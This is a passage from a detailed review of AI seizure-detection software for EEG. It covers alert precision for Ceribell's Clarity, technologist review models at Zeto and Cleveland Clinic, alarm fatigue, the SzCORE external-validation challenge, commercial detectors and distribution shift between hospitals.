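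A second component runs in parallel and looks for longer episodes. It gives a positive result after ten minutes of continuous seizure activity, or when seizures take up at least 20% of any hour. In 2023 the FDA cleared this component for diagnosing status epilepticus on EEG in adults at risk of seizures. But according to the FDA's summary for the detection software, the notifications cannot replace an expert watching the EEG. Staff who use Ceribell's products therefore need to know which output they are looking at. A rival system, Natus's BrainWatch, now has clearance for the same diagnosis, according to Xtalks' *FDA Clears Natus BrainWatch for Bedside Detection of Electrographic Status Epilepticus*.

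### How often an alert is right

Several groups have compared Clarity's 90% alert with expert readings made afterwards. AJMC's *Ceribell's Status Epilepticus Software Receives FDA Clearance With CMS NTAP Coverage Included* gives the counts from the first large test, at six US hospitals. Practical Neurology's *Rapid Response EEG Shows Class II Evidence for Reliably Detecting Status Epilepticus* (2025) summarises a study at three Yale-affiliated hospitals. Richard, Schriger and Weingrow (*Rapid Electroencephalography and Artificial Intelligence*, 2024) enrolled emergency patients with unexplained confusion or drowsiness at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Shivamurthy, Criscuolo and colleagues (*AI-Based Detection of Seizure and Nonconvulsive Status Epilepticus in a Community Hospital*, 2025) reviewed three months of patients at their own hospital. The table also includes the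 604 recordings used by Alsherbini and colleagues, who counted an alert from either component, and a test of a newer version of Clarity, *Accuracy of Seizure Burden Monitoring and Detection of Status Epilepticus*.

| Setting | Recordings or patients | Cases found | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six US hospitals | 353 | 9 of 9 | 24 | 27% |
| Three Yale-affiliated hospitals | about 230 | 3 of 7 | 6 | 33% |
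| UCLA emergency department | 108 | 2 of 3 | 3 | 40% |
| Three hospital systems (Alsherbini) | 604 | 7 of 8 | 36 | 16% |
| Community hospital (Shivamurthy) | 166 | 1 of 1 | 5 | 17% |
| Test of version 8 | 1,340 | 24 of 25 | about 68 | 26% |

(The counts for the Yale-affiliated hospitals and the false alerts for version 8 are worked out from published percentages. The UCLA cases include seizures as well as status epilepticus.)

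In every study, most alerts were false, mainly because status epilepticus was rare, at 1% to 3% of recordings. The software gave a false alert in only about 3% to 7% of recordings without status epilepticus.

Sensitivity is harder to judge. The studies with the best results had links to Ceribell or used its data, while in the UCLA study, which had no outside funding, Clarity detected two of three cases. The lowest figure, three of seven, has an interval of 10% to 82%, which is too wide to show whether sensitivity is good or poor. Software changes may also explain some of the differences. In a study of 21 patients who were comatose after cardiac arrest, listed in *Point-of-Care Electroencephalography in Acute Neurological Care*, four had seizures and version 4 of Clarity marked none of them. Parvizi, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), who include some of Clarity's developers, replied in *Gaining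 Clarity on the Claritɣ Algorithm* that it was never designed to replace trained clinicians who read the EEG in light of the patient's condition.

The lower 10% threshold is meant for ruling out status epilepticus. At the Yale-affiliated hospitals it found 86% of the cases, but only 11% of the recordings it flagged had status. Of the patients whose burden stayed below 10%, 99% did not have status. But only about 3% of all the patients had status, so a device that never gave an alert would have been right 97% of the time. If a patient's seizures seem likely on other grounds, a low reading is less reassuring than the 99% suggests.

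### From an alert to a drug

A hospital that uses these alerts has to decide who may act on them. Under the protocol at Shivamurthy and colleagues' hospital, if the burden reaches 90% and clinical suspicion of seizures is high, staff treat the patient and call neurology to review the EEG. Otherwise, they request an urgent or routine reading and wait for the result. In the hospital's three months of records, the one patient with nonconvulsive status epilepticus received an intravenous drug within 30 minutes of the alert.

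Staff also treated some of the five patients whose EEG reports did not confirm status epilepticus. Their EEG findings included seizures without outward signs and fast periodic discharges, and neurologists helped decide on treatment. Some of these patients may well have needed a drug, since experts disagree about when such patterns count as seizures. Shivamurthy and colleagues believe that clinical judgement and urgent review limited the harm from false alerts, but they cannot show this without a comparison group. Ceribell funded the study.

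The protocol relies on a neurologist being available quickly. Sheikh, Haynes and colleagues (2025), in *Utility of Rapid-Response EEG's Seizure Detection Algorithm*, studied a small Virginia hospital with no neurologist. Of 83 patients who wore the headband, at least 39 were awake and behaving as usual, so were unlikely to be in status epilepticus. Rapid blinking, chewing and loose electrodes raised the reported seizure burden to between 20% and 90% in some patients, and ordinary slow rhythms raised it above 90% in others. An expert would recognise most of these causes from the EEG, but bedside staff mainly see the burden percentage.

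None of these studies shows whether alerts improve patients' health, because they compared Clarity with expert readings rather than comparing patients with and without alerts. Earlier work cited in *Association Between Functional Outcomes at Discharge and Seizure Burden* found that patients with more seizure activity tend to leave hospital in a worse state. But a more severe brain injury is likely to cause both more seizures and a poorer recovery, whatever the treatment. In the Swiss trial, continuous EEG detected more seizures but did not lower mortality, which is a reason not to assume that alerts help patients.

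### Who checks the alert

Two staffing models from 2026 put a technologist between the software and the treating team. Zeto (2026), which sells a headset that covers the whole head, announced in April that technologists from another company, Stratus, would check its software's findings for hospital customers. They review the first hour of each recording and send a report about 15 minutes later. The software is encevis, the commercial detector from the Sydney comparison, though probably in a different version.

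Cleveland Clinic plans to put technologists in a central hub. Software from the start-up Piramidal would monitor hundreds of beds across the clinic's hospitals. When it detected a seizure or another important change, it would move that patient's EEG to a 98-inch screen. A technologist would confirm or reclassify the finding and decide whether to call the treating team.

| | Zeto | Cleveland Clinic |
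|---|---|---|
| What the technologist checks | Software findings from the first hour | Each finding, as the software marks it |
| When staff hear | About 15 minutes after the first hour | As soon as the technologist confirms it |
| Later seizures | Software output only | The same check as earlier ones |
| Who interprets the EEG | Neurologist or other physician | Physician |
| Status | Launched April 2026 | Not yet in clinical use in September 2026 |

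Zeto's report comes too late for the first treatment decision. If a seizure begins ten minutes into the recording, the confirmation arrives 65 minutes later. Staff can see the software's output in the meantime, but they must decide whether to act on an unconfirmed alert. The report is more useful for later decisions, such as whether to give a second drug or transfer the patient. Zeto's announcement includes no accuracy figures. The company describes the check as a technical review and leaves diagnosis to the physician.

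The hub could confirm alerts within minutes throughout the recording, depending on how many arrive together and whether one technologist can keep up with them.

The clinic has tested the Piramidal software only on past recordings. Three senior EEG readers and three physicians at the clinic labelled thousands of hours of its EEG, which the developers used to fine-tune a model first trained on public data. In the pilot, the software identified nine of ten seizures. The clinic also reports a "specificity" of about 90%, but it describes this as nine of every ten flagged events being real seizures, which is precision.

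The two measures would mean very different things on a ward. If the software left 90% of seizure-free ten-second windows unmarked, it would falsely mark 864 windows in a day without seizures, and the hub would be useless. A precision of 90% is far better, but precision depends on how common seizures were in the pilot, which the clinic's article does not report. If the software raised nine true alarms for each false one in the pilot, it would raise only 0.9 for each false one on a ward where seizures were a tenth as common, and precision would fall to 47%. The hub is meant to cover general medical intensive care as well as neurological wards, so it would probably monitor many patients who never have a seizure.

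In April, the clinic expected FDA approval within months. It was still waiting on 2 September, according to Imad Najm, the director of its epilepsy centre, in Cleveland Clinic's *Integrating AI Into EEG Evaluation and Epilepsy Care* (2026). He hoped for approval in the last quarter of the year, followed by small-scale use and then the hub in a new building in early 2027. The clinic therefore has no measurements from the ward to support its projection that EEG review will fall from two or three hours to 10 or 15 minutes.

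### Alarm fatigue

People who hear many unimportant alarms begin to respond more slowly or silence them, which is called alarm fatigue. Pavel and colleagues chose a high threshold for ANSeR for this reason. In an earlier test, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 raised the share of seizures detected from 52.6% to 75.0%, but also raised the false alarm rate from 0.04 to 0.36 per hour. In a unit with ten monitored babies, false alarms would rise from about ten a day to 86, or one every 17 minutes. Pavel and colleagues judged that staff who heard so many would lose confidence in the algorithm and might turn off the sound, which would also silence alerts for real seizures.

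The trial provides little evidence of how staff responded to alarms. Staff missed six babies with seizures in the ANSeR group, and the algorithm had raised no alarm for two of them. It apparently did raise one for the other four, but staff neither recorded a seizure nor gave a drug. The hourly forms do not show whether staff looked at the EEG and disagreed, reached the cot after a short seizure had ended, or did not respond.

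Alsherbini and colleagues argue that Clarity's false alerts should cause little fatigue because most occur when the EEG is abnormal. Of the 36 false alerts in their 604 recordings, only two came from EEGs in which no reviewer saw any epileptiform activity. By the majority's reading, 17 showed patterns that resemble seizures, three showed short seizures and 13 showed marked slowing. The argument is reasonable for the seizure-like patterns and short seizures, which a neurologist would want to see. It is weaker for slowing, which is common in sedated and seriously ill patients and is not by itself a reason to give an antiseizure drug. A nurse who has called a neurologist at night about status epilepticus will probably see "slow, but no seizures" as a false alarm. Children's recordings produced more false alerts without any abnormality. In *Pediatric Clarity*, eight of 43 false alerts came from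 normal EEGs.

Regulators' limits allow many false alerts. According to the summary of Ceribell's 2025 clearance on Innolitics, the upper end of the interval for false positives could reach 0.446 per hour, or nearly 11 a day for one patient. Actual rates can be lower. A Ceribell program for marking epileptiform abnormalities, cleared in June 2026, had between 0.052 and 0.286 false positives per hour, depending on how continuous the abnormality had to be (Innolitics, 2026). Even the lowest of these rates, a little over one a day per patient, would give a hub with 200 beds about 250 false alerts a day, or one every six minutes. A technologist could dismiss that many if each took only seconds, as in the Sydney pilot, though few would do it as well at the end of a night shift as at the start.

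A hospital can also cut false alerts without changing the threshold by being more selective about whom it monitors. In Alsherbini and colleagues' recordings, 1.3% of patients had status epilepticus and 16% of alerts were correct. With the same sensitivity and specificity, 61% of alerts would be correct in a group where 10% of patients had it. The real gain would be smaller, because high-risk patients also have more of the borderline patterns that set off false alerts. At the Virginia hospital, Sheikh and colleagues are changing the headband's electronic order form to direct it to high-risk patients and teaching the doctors who order it which patients those are.

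## Results at hospitals that did not supply the training data

A detector's published sensitivity or false alarm rate is measured on one set of patients. Another hospital has different patients, equipment and people reading the recordings, so the figure is a useful guide there only if the test recordings differed from the training data in similar ways.

### Four strengths of test

Evaluators can separate testing from training in four main ways, listed here from weakest to strongest.

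1. They test on new recordings of patients who also supplied training data. A model can then score well by having learned what those patients' seizures look like. Splitting the same recording at random is weaker still. *Artificial intelligence for automated detection of interictal epileptiform discharges*, a review of software for the brief discharges between seizures, lists a study of 11 children in which overlapping one-second segments went to training or testing at random. Overlapping segments share part of their signal, so pieces of the training data turned up in the test.
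2. They test on new patients at the same hospital, as the SPaRCNet and Stanford groups did. The patients are strangers to the model, but the amplifiers and the labelling staff stay the same.
3. They test at one new hospital, as in the Sydney study and the ProtoPMed-EEG test at Brigham and Women's. This is external validation, but a single result cannot show whether that hospital was unusually easy or unusually hard.
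4. They test at several new hospitals, which shows how widely the results vary.

Testing a detector on patients it was trained on is fair if a hospital intends to train it on each patient first. For any other use, such testing is likely to overstate the detector's performance. Who runs the test also matters, because developers who can see the test recordings can keep adjusting their model until it does well on them, even without meaning to.

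Published averages combine all these kinds of test. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, a review, cites a 2025 meta-analysis of 93 datasets with a pooled sensitivity of 96%, a specificity of 97% and an AUROC of 0.99. The review warns that internal testing and patients who appear in both training and test data may have inflated these figures. Even if the specificity is accurate, 97% on ten-second windows would mean about 260 windows falsely marked as seizures per day. In *Benchmark of EEG-based seizure detection algorithms with SzCORE*, researchers rebuilt three published detectors and scored them by the same rules. Sensitivity was above 90%, but precision was only 10% to 40%, and the scores differed significantly from the published ones.

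### The SzCORE challenge

The largest independent comparison so far is the 2025 challenge that used the SzCORE rules. *Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection* (Dan, Shahbazinia and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. Nineteen teams submitted 30 finished detectors as sealed software packages, and the organisers ran them on recordings the teams had never seen. Two crashed, leaving 28 detectors based on 20 methods. Fifteen of the 20 methods had used Temple's seizure recordings for training.

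The test recordings came from the Filadelfia epilepsy centre in Denmark. They covered 4,360 hours from 65 patients and included 398 seizures. The patients were 5 to 66 years old, and eight were children. Three neurophysiologists labelled the seizures independently and settled disagreements by discussion. Ceribell paid for the contest's prizes but gave up any control over the contest.

The table shows 12 of the 28 results, averaged over patients.

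| Algorithm | Sensitivity | False alarms per day | Precision | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sz Transformer (winner) | 37% | 1 | 29% | 32% |
| Van Gogh Detect | 39% | 3 | 25% | 30% |
| DeepSOZ-HEM | 58% | 14 | 21% | 30% |
| S4Seizure v2 | 30% | 2 | 25% | 27% |
| S4Seizure v1 | 49% | 7 | 19% | 27% |
| HySEIZa v1 | 60% | 13 | 15% | 24% |
| S4Seizure v3 | 56% | 13 | 14% | 22% |
| HySEIZa v2 | 72% | 29 | 8% | 14% |
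| eventNet | 60% | 20 | 8% | 14% |
| Random Forest | 5% | 1 | 4% | 5% |
| eegwavenet | 92% | 237 | 1% | 2% |
| STORM | 99% | 290 | 1% | 2% |

The winner found 37% of seizures with 1.34 false alarms a day. Seventeen of the 28 entries had an F1 score below 10%.

The high sensitivities at the bottom of the table are worth very little. The scoring rules split long events every five minutes, so a detector that marked every second of a recording as seizure would produce 288 events a day. STORM's 290 false alarms a day are about the same, and eegwavenet's 237 are not far below.

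The three versions of S4Seizure differ in their thresholds. Moving from v2 to v1 raised sensitivity from 30% to 49% and false alarms from two to seven a day, while the F1 score stayed at 27%. The organisers ranked entries by F1, but a hospital that has experts check every alarm would probably prefer v1 or DeepSOZ-HEM. At the Sydney reviewers' pace of eight seconds per alarm, checking DeepSOZ-HEM's 14 false alarms would take less than two minutes a day, and the reviewer could find up to 58% of the seizures instead of 37%. Several entries besides the winner found more than half of the seizures at a false alarm rate that a reviewer could manage. *Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection* states in its lay summary that even the best models detected only about a third of the seizures, which is true of the winner but not of these entries.

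Even so, the results are well below those in the literature. The REAL‐ASE trial protocol cites a review in which published detectors had a median sensitivity of 81.4% and a median of about seven false alarms a day. In Denmark, S4Seizure v1 also raised seven false alarms a day but detected 49% of seizures.

### Differences between patients

In 15 of the 65 patients (23%), all of the top five entries had an F1 score of zero, which means that none of them found a single seizure. The averages do not show these failures. Two of the five entries were versions of S4Seizure, so four different methods failed on the same patients. Every patient had at least one seizure with a visible EEG pattern, so the failures were not due to seizures that left no trace at the scalp. A hospital that reviewed only the alarms from one of these detectors would have reported no seizures for any of these 15 patients.

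Only one of the 398 seizures went undetected by all 28 algorithms. Several of the algorithms marked a large part of every recording, which makes this result less encouraging.

The detector with the best average score was not the most consistent across patients. Dan and colleagues ranked the 28 algorithms for each patient and then averaged the ranks. HySEIZa v1 came first with an average rank of 9.3, although its F1 score was only 24%. The detector with the best average score had an average rank of 12. A detector that raises few alarms tends to score very well or not at all for a given patient, and the good scores can lift its average. The difference between the two detectors was not statistically significant, and neither were the differences between HySEIZa v1 and six other entries. With 65 patients, the order at the top could easily have been different.

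Detectors differed much more in their false alarms than in the seizures they missed. For 91% of the false alarms, fewer than a quarter of the detectors had marked the same stretch of recording. If most false alarms are specific to one detector, averaging the scores of several detectors should remove many of them.

### What the developers had reported

Most teams had also tested their own detectors, usually on recordings held back from the training set. The table compares some of their F1 scores with the results in Denmark.

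| Algorithm | F1 score reported by developers | F1 score in Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 80–90% | 3% |
| NE Illusion 1 (three versions) | 82% | 0–3% |
| Random Forest | 80% | 5% |
| Channel-adaptive | 78% | 7% |
| Gradient Boost (three versions) | 72% | 3–7% |
| S4Seizure (three versions) | 62–70% | 22–27% |
| eventNet | 22–52% | 14% |
| zhu-transformer | 11–51% | 19% |

The teams with the highest claims did worst. The two that gave wide ranges came closest, and zhu-transformer's range even included its Danish score.

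Moving to a new hospital does not explain the whole gap. The teams did not all score their detectors by the same rules. *SzCORE framework for validation of epileptic seizure detection algorithms*, a page from EPFL, the Swiss university behind the challenge, warns that the same algorithm can produce "radically different results" depending on the data chosen, how the data are divided and which measures are used. The F1 score also falls where seizures are rare, because precision falls.

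In *LookAroundNet*, Sverrisson and Guðmundsson (2026) show how large this effect can be with a newer detector. They trained the model to classify 16 seconds of EEG at a time, using the 32 seconds before and after as context. The training data were Temple's recordings and a private collection of home recordings from Kvikna Medical, a maker of EEG products. They then tested the model on new patients from both collections and on public recordings from hospitals in Siena, Italy, and Leuven, Belgium, neither of which had supplied training data. They used the same threshold for every test and scored all the results with SzCORE.

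| Test recordings | Patients | Seizures per day of recording | Sensitivity | False alarms per day | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temple, new patients | 43 | 89 | 74% | 12.7 | 72% |
| Kvikna, new patients | 49 | 3.9 | 47% | 6.5 | 22% |
| Siena, new hospital | 14 | 7.9 | 69% | 3.2 | 55% |
| Leuven, new hospital | 42 | 1.0 | 59% | 1.7 | 26% |

The F1 score fell from 72% at Temple to 26% at Leuven, even though the false alarm rate at Leuven was less than one-seventh of Temple's. Sensitivity fell by 16 points, but most of the drop in F1 reflects how rarely the Leuven patients had seizures. The Danish patients had about two seizures a day, so a detector first tested on Temple's recordings would have shown a large drop in F1 on theirs even if it had worked just as well. Seizure frequency does not explain the poor performance of a detector such as Random Forest, which found only 5% of the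 Danish seizures.

The table also shows that LookAroundNet did worse on new patients from Kvikna's collection, which had supplied much of its training data, than at either of the hospitals it had never trained on. The Kvikna patients moved freely about their homes, and a few recordings with loose electrodes accounted for a large part of the false alarms. Some of the other alarms counted as false were real seizures that the people who labelled the recordings had missed.

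### The same detectors at other hospitals

The challenge tested detectors at one new hospital. For entries with public code, Dan and colleagues added results from other collections, including Siena and Leuven. The table gives each detector's F1 scores, except on collections it was trained on.

| Algorithm | Denmark | Leuven | Siena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sz Transformer | 32% | 36% | – |
| DeepSOZ-HEM | 30% | 24% | – |
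| zhu-transformer | 19% | 11% | 48% |
| eventNet | 14% | 22% | 53% |
| SeizUnet | 11% | 32% | 20% |
| DynaSD | 6% | 7% | 17% |

The detectors ranked in a similar order on the Denmark and Leuven recordings, which are both long and continuous. The rank correlation was 0.82, where 1 would mean the same order. The correlation with Denmark was 0.73 for Siena, where the researchers who published the data had selected which recordings to include, and 0.54 for Temple. A detector's rank on Temple's recordings, which most developers train on, therefore poorly predicts its rank in an epilepsy monitoring unit.

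SeizUnet is the main exception to the agreement between the Danish and Leuven results. It scored 32% in Leuven, close to the winner's score, but only 11% in Denmark. Its developers had trained it partly on a later collection from the Leuven group, so Leuven may not have been an entirely unseen site. Testing it in only one of these places would have given a misleading picture of its performance.

The organisers have kept the benchmark open, so developers can submit new detectors to run on the private Danish recordings, and other hospitals can add their own recordings. Sverrisson and Guðmundsson compared LookAroundNet with the benchmark's published results. On the Leuven recordings, the challenge winner, which they call EEG-U-Transformer, found 37.5% of seizures with 0.9 false alarms a day. An average of three LookAroundNet models with different context windows found 49.0% with 0.4 false alarms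 a day. They also report that, in Leuven, averaging cut the false alarm rate by about three-quarters compared with a single model, while sensitivity fell from 58.5% to 49.0%. The drop in false alarms fits the finding that detectors mostly make different false alarms.

LookAroundNet's lead is promising but less reliable than a result from the challenge, because its developers ran the tests themselves, on public recordings, and compared many designs on the same test sets. Sverrisson also worked for a company linked to Kvikna Medical during part of the study. Testing the model blind on the Danish recordings would provide stronger evidence.

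### Why the winner's score fell from 43% to 32%

In May 2025, the organisers first reported an F1 score of 43% for the winner. Their paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning reports 32% for the same detector on the same 65 patients. Dan and colleagues do not explain the change, but the likely reason is how they scored patients for whom a detector raised no alarm.

When a detector raises no alarms, its precision is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The 2026 version counts it as zero. Suppose a detector finds four of patient A's five seizures without a false alarm, but raises no alarms for patient B, who also had seizures. Its average sensitivity is 40%. Its average precision is 100% if the evaluator leaves B out and 50% if B counts as zero. The F1 score calculated from these averages is 57% with the first method and 44% with the second, for the same detector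 output.

The Leuven results support this explanation. Sverrisson and Guðmundsson quote a benchmark F1 score of 45.5% for the winner there, while the 2026 version gives 36%. For eventNet, the two figures are 22.1% and 22%. EventNet raised about 20 false alarms a day in Leuven, so it must have raised at least one for nearly every patient, and a rule about patients without alarms would hardly affect its score. The winner raised fewer than one a day, so the rule would lower its score a lot.

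The lower F1 score is more useful to a hospital because a detector cannot improve its average by raising no alarms for difficult patients. The sensitivity of 37% and the rate of 1.34 false alarms a day are safer to quote than either F1 score because they do not depend on how patients without alarms are scored.

The revision also weakens the claim in Dan and colleagues' abstract that the best algorithm surpassed earlier methods, including commercial ones. *Systematic analysis and comparison of commercial seizure‐detection software* (Koren, Hafner and colleagues, 2021) tested the commercial products Besa 2.0, Encevis 1.7 and Persyst 13. Encevis had an F1 score of 44.1%, almost level with the winner's original 43% but well above its revised 32%. The 2021 study used different patients and slightly more lenient scoring, so the comparison does not show that either is better.

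### Commercial products

Two of those products have since had major updates. In *Systematic comparison of Commercial seizure detection Software*, Koren, Colabrese and colleagues (2025) ran encevis 2.0 and Persyst 14 on 6,826 hours of video-EEG monitoring from 80 patients with 912 seizures. The ranges below cover the sensitivity settings they tried.

| Product | Sensitivity, averaged over patients | False alarms per day |
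|---|---|---|
| encevis 2.0 | 80.7–89.1% | 12–22 |
| Persyst 14 | 67.3–71.1% | 2–4 |

Encevis is better suited to reviewing recordings, and Persyst to live alarms. A reviewer who accepts 95% of the real seizures the software flags would find about 85% of all seizures with encevis at its most sensitive setting and about 68% with Persyst. Checking the extra false alarms from encevis would take two or three minutes a day at the Sydney pace. But on a ward with ten monitored patients and live alarms, encevis would raise 120 to 220 false alarms a day, compared with 20 to 40 for Persyst.

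Compared with their previous versions, encevis was more sensitive but raised more false alarms, while Persyst was less sensitive but raised fewer. Results for one version therefore do not reliably predict results for the next. This matters in practice because new versions come out faster than studies of them. NICE, which writes guidance for the National Health Service in England, has been assessing encevis and Persyst 15, which is one version later than the Persyst software in the 80-patient comparison.

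The study has a commercial connection, since the Austrian Institute of Technology, which developed encevis, lists it among its publications. At least one author presumably works there. It is also unclear whether the test was external for both products. If the hospital had supplied recordings to develop either one, that product would have had an advantage, even with new patients.

A company's own figures can be considerably better than those from a comparison study. Persyst reports on its website that version 14 raises 2.3 false alarms a day when set to match version 13's sensitivity of 82.5%. In the 80-patient study, version 14 had a similar false alarm rate but found only about 70% of seizures. Persyst measured sensitivity by comparing the software with one expert at a time, so some of the difference may come from the scoring method.

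Encevis did much worse in the Sydney pilot, where it found 40 of 64 seizures (62.5%) with seven false alarms a day. At least three differences besides the change of hospital could explain the gap between 62.5% and 81–89%.

The Sydney researchers published their results in 2021, so they almost certainly used an earlier version. In the 2025 comparison, the update raised both sensitivity and false alarms, and the two studies differ in the same way.

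The patients also differed. Those in the 2025 comparison averaged 11.4 seizures each, while most of the Sydney sessions contained none. The Sydney reference also favoured the rival system.

Finally, the Sydney figure pools all seizures, whereas the 2025 figure averages the sensitivities of individual patients. Suppose a detector finds 5 of one patient's 17 seizures, both of a second patient's seizures, and a third patient's only seizure. Pooled sensitivity is 8 out of 20, or 40%. The average over patients is 76%, because each patient counts equally, regardless of how many seizures they had. Converting one figure into the other would require encevis's results for each Sydney session.

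Both products look far better than the challenge entries. Persyst 14 found about 70% of seizures with two to four false alarms a day, while Van Gogh Detect, a challenge entry, found 39% with three. Both figures are averages over patients, so the pooling problem doesn't affect this comparison. The Danish patients' seizures may have been harder to detect, and the studies may have scored alarms differently, but the gap is large enough that the commercial software may well be better. Testing all of the programs on the same recordings would show whether it is.

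Koren and colleagues, who collaborate with the software's makers, consider it ready for routine use, provided that it is supervised by staff who have a sound knowledge of EEG and know the weaknesses of the product they are using. *Automated seizure detection in an EMU setting*, a Dutch study by Reus, Visser and colleagues, tested Persyst, Encevis and BESA on 286 long recordings in combination with staff who watched the patients live.

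### A newborn detector that held up better

The most encouraging result at new sites comes from a study of newborns. In *Scaling convolutional neural networks achieves expert level seizure detection in neonatal EEG*, Hogan, Mathieson and colleagues (2025) developed a neural network on more than 50,000 hours of EEG from 202 babies, containing 12,402 seizures. They then tested it on two independent collections, from 51 and 79 babies. Several experts had labelled each collection.

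The 50,000 hours refer to single-channel EEG. That is about 250 hours per baby, or more than ten days, so the total probably counts each channel of a recording separately. If each recording had eight channels, the total would be about 6,000 hours of monitoring.

The main test was whether the network could take an expert's place. The researchers measured agreement among the experts using kappa, then replaced one expert with the network and measured agreement again. If the network's marks were worse than an expert's, agreement should fall. The change in kappa stayed below 0.094 in both collections and was not statistically significant. With 51 or 79 babies, the test could have missed a small loss, so the result does not prove that the network is equal to an expert. The test is still stricter than comparing the network with the majority label alone, because it accounts for the experts' own disagreements.

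On an open-access dataset, the largest version of the network had an AUROC of 0.982 and a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.764. The coefficient combines correct and incorrect marks, including true negatives (TN, windows that both the detector and the expert left unmarked):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect detector scores 1 and a random one scores about 0. In the invented hour used earlier to explain scoring, Detector A marked only parts of what the expert marked and would score 0.30 by window. Detector B marked the long seizure exactly but missed the short one, and would score 0.89.

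There are several possible reasons why this detector did so well on new babies while the adult ones struggled in Denmark.

The amount of training data is the best-supported explanation, because Hogan and colleagues varied it. More data improved the Matthews coefficient by up to 50%, while a larger network improved it by up to 15%. Their set had about five times as many seizures as the 2,421 in Temple's training set, but no more patients than Temple's 579, of whom 208 had seizures. If quantity is the explanation, the number of labelled seizures must be what matters. Label quality may be the explanation instead, since trained undergraduates marked the seizures in Temple's recordings. Sverrisson and Guðmundsson found that adding Kvikna's large collection to Temple's improved their model overall, but adding the small Siena set produced many more false alarms.

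The task may also be narrower, because all the babies were newborns, while patients in the Danish test ranged from young children to people in their sixties. A network that learns from one channel at a time also depends less on which electrodes a hospital uses. *Validation of an Automated Seizure Detection Procedure for Multi-Channel Neonatal EEG* gives some support for this. It reports that a simpler newborn detector, trained on one dataset, remained robust when tested on 23 babies recorded with nine electrodes instead of 19. An EEG equipment company publishes the abstract on its website.

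But part of the contrast comes from how the studies measured performance. Agreement with experts is an easier standard than finding every seizure, because experts miss some seizures and disagree about others. The experts in the SPaRCNet study recognised, on average, only about half of the seizure segments. The Danish test measured the share of seizures found and the number of false alarms per day, but Hogan and colleagues' headline results include neither. The newborn result is good evidence that a detector can keep its performance at new sites when it has enough seizures to learn from. It does not show that babies' seizures are easier to detect than adults', or how often the software would disturb a nurse.

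### Results side by side

The table brings together the main external results, along with the commercial tests, in which the training data are not public.

| Detector | Training data | Test data | Patients | Sensitivity | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sz Transformer | Temple and Siena | Filadelfia, Denmark | 65 | 37% | 1.3 |
| S4Seizure v1 | Temple | Filadelfia, Denmark | 65 | 49% | 7 |
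| DeepSOZ-HEM | Temple and Siena | Filadelfia, Denmark | 65 | 58% | 14 |
| Sz Transformer | Temple and Siena | Leuven, Belgium | 42 | 37.5% | 0.9 |
| LookAroundNet (three models) | Temple and Kvikna | Leuven, Belgium | 42 | 49% | 0.4 |
| LookAroundNet (three models) | Temple and Kvikna | Siena, Italy | 14 | 63% | 0.8 |
| Sydney detector, without review | Temple | Royal Prince Alfred, Sydney | 192 | 77% | 56 |
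| encevis, earlier version | Not public | Royal Prince Alfred, Sydney | 66 sessions | 62.5% | 7 |
| encevis 2.0 | Not public | Video-EEG monitoring | 80 | 81–89% | 12–22 |
| Persyst 14 | Not public | Video-EEG monitoring | 80 | 67–71% | 2–4 |
| Hogan and colleagues' network | 202 newborns | Two newborn collections | 51 and 79 | Agreement with experts instead | Agreement with experts instead |

Readers can compare the three Danish rows with one another because the patients, labels and scoring were the same. The same is true of encevis 2.0 and Persyst 14, and of the two Leuven rows, except that the developers of LookAroundNet ran their own test. The Danish, Leuven and Siena rows share the SzCORE rules but not the patients, so a difference between them could come from either the hospital or the particular patients tested.

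The two Sydney rows come from the same hospital but cannot be compared with each other, because one covers 192 patients and uses the hospital's old annotations, while the other covers the small pilot and uses its revised reference. Neither can be compared with the Danish rows or the 80-patient study, because the Sydney figures pool all seizures. The newborn row cannot be compared with any of the others.

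## Why performance changes between hospitals

A detector can score worse at a new hospital because it recognises seizures less well there. Its score can also fall when it recognises them equally well, if the patients have fewer seizures or the evaluators count differently.

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The difference may be in the signal, the patients, how often seizures occur or how experts label them. Most comparisons between hospitals change all of these at once, so researchers cannot tell from a lower score what caused it. To measure the effect of one difference, they have to change it and keep everything else fixed.

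### Amplifiers, filters and mains hum

Kuruppu, Wagh and colleagues explain in *EEG Foundation Models* (2025) that EEG hardware varies in sampling rate, filtering, amplification and background noise. Two machines recording the same seizure will therefore produce slightly different traces. Software can convert the sampling rate, but mistakes can happen. If a program designed for 256 samples a second receives 512, it will treat each second as two, and a rhythm of three waves a second will look like one and a half. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) lists different hardware and accidental preprocessing mismatches among the sources of distribution shift.

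The most direct experiment on signal quality is in a preprint, *RobustSeiz*. Mohammadi and Zarei (2026) ran SeizureTransformer, which won the 2025 challenge under the name Sz Transformer, on Temple's test recordings before and after altering the signals in software. The patients, seizures and labels stayed the same, so any change in the results came from the signal.

| Change to the signal | Sensitivity | False alarms per day |
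|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 16.7 |
| Resampled to 200 Hz and back | 57% | 17.3 |
| Resampled to 50 Hz and back | 60% | 24.1 |
| Digitised coarsely (5 bits) | 54% | 13.7 |
| Strong 60 Hz mains hum | 59% | 12.8 |
| Frequent large spikes | 49% | 8.3 |
| Random noise as strong as the EEG | 36% | 1.5 |

The sampling rate had little effect at realistic values. Hospitals usually record at 256 Hz or more, and converting to 200 Hz barely changed the detector's performance. Heavy noise had a much larger effect, causing the detector to miss more seizures but also raise far fewer false alarms.

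Mohammadi and Zarei report that four different band-pass filters left every score unchanged, but the filtered signals probably never reached the detector in the main run. One of the filters removed everything above 25 Hz. Resampling to 50 Hz does the same, and it raised false alarms by 44%. In a smaller run on ten patients, the researchers ran the model repeatedly with random parts of it switched off, and the same filters raised the share of votes for seizure to roughly two to four times its usual level. The 15 tests of poor electrode contact also match the unaltered result exactly, so they are weak evidence that the detector can handle poor contact.

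Mains electricity can add hum to EEG recordings, at 60 Hz in the United States and 50 Hz in Europe. According to Dan and colleagues' published list of entries, SeizureTransformer filters out 60 Hz, which suits Temple's recordings but not the Danish ones. Mohammadi and Zarei added 50 Hz hum that was 3% to 5% as strong as the EEG and found almost no effect, so weak hum at that frequency seems harmless. They tested strong hum only at 60 Hz, which the detector removes anyway, so the effect of strong 50 Hz hum remains untested.

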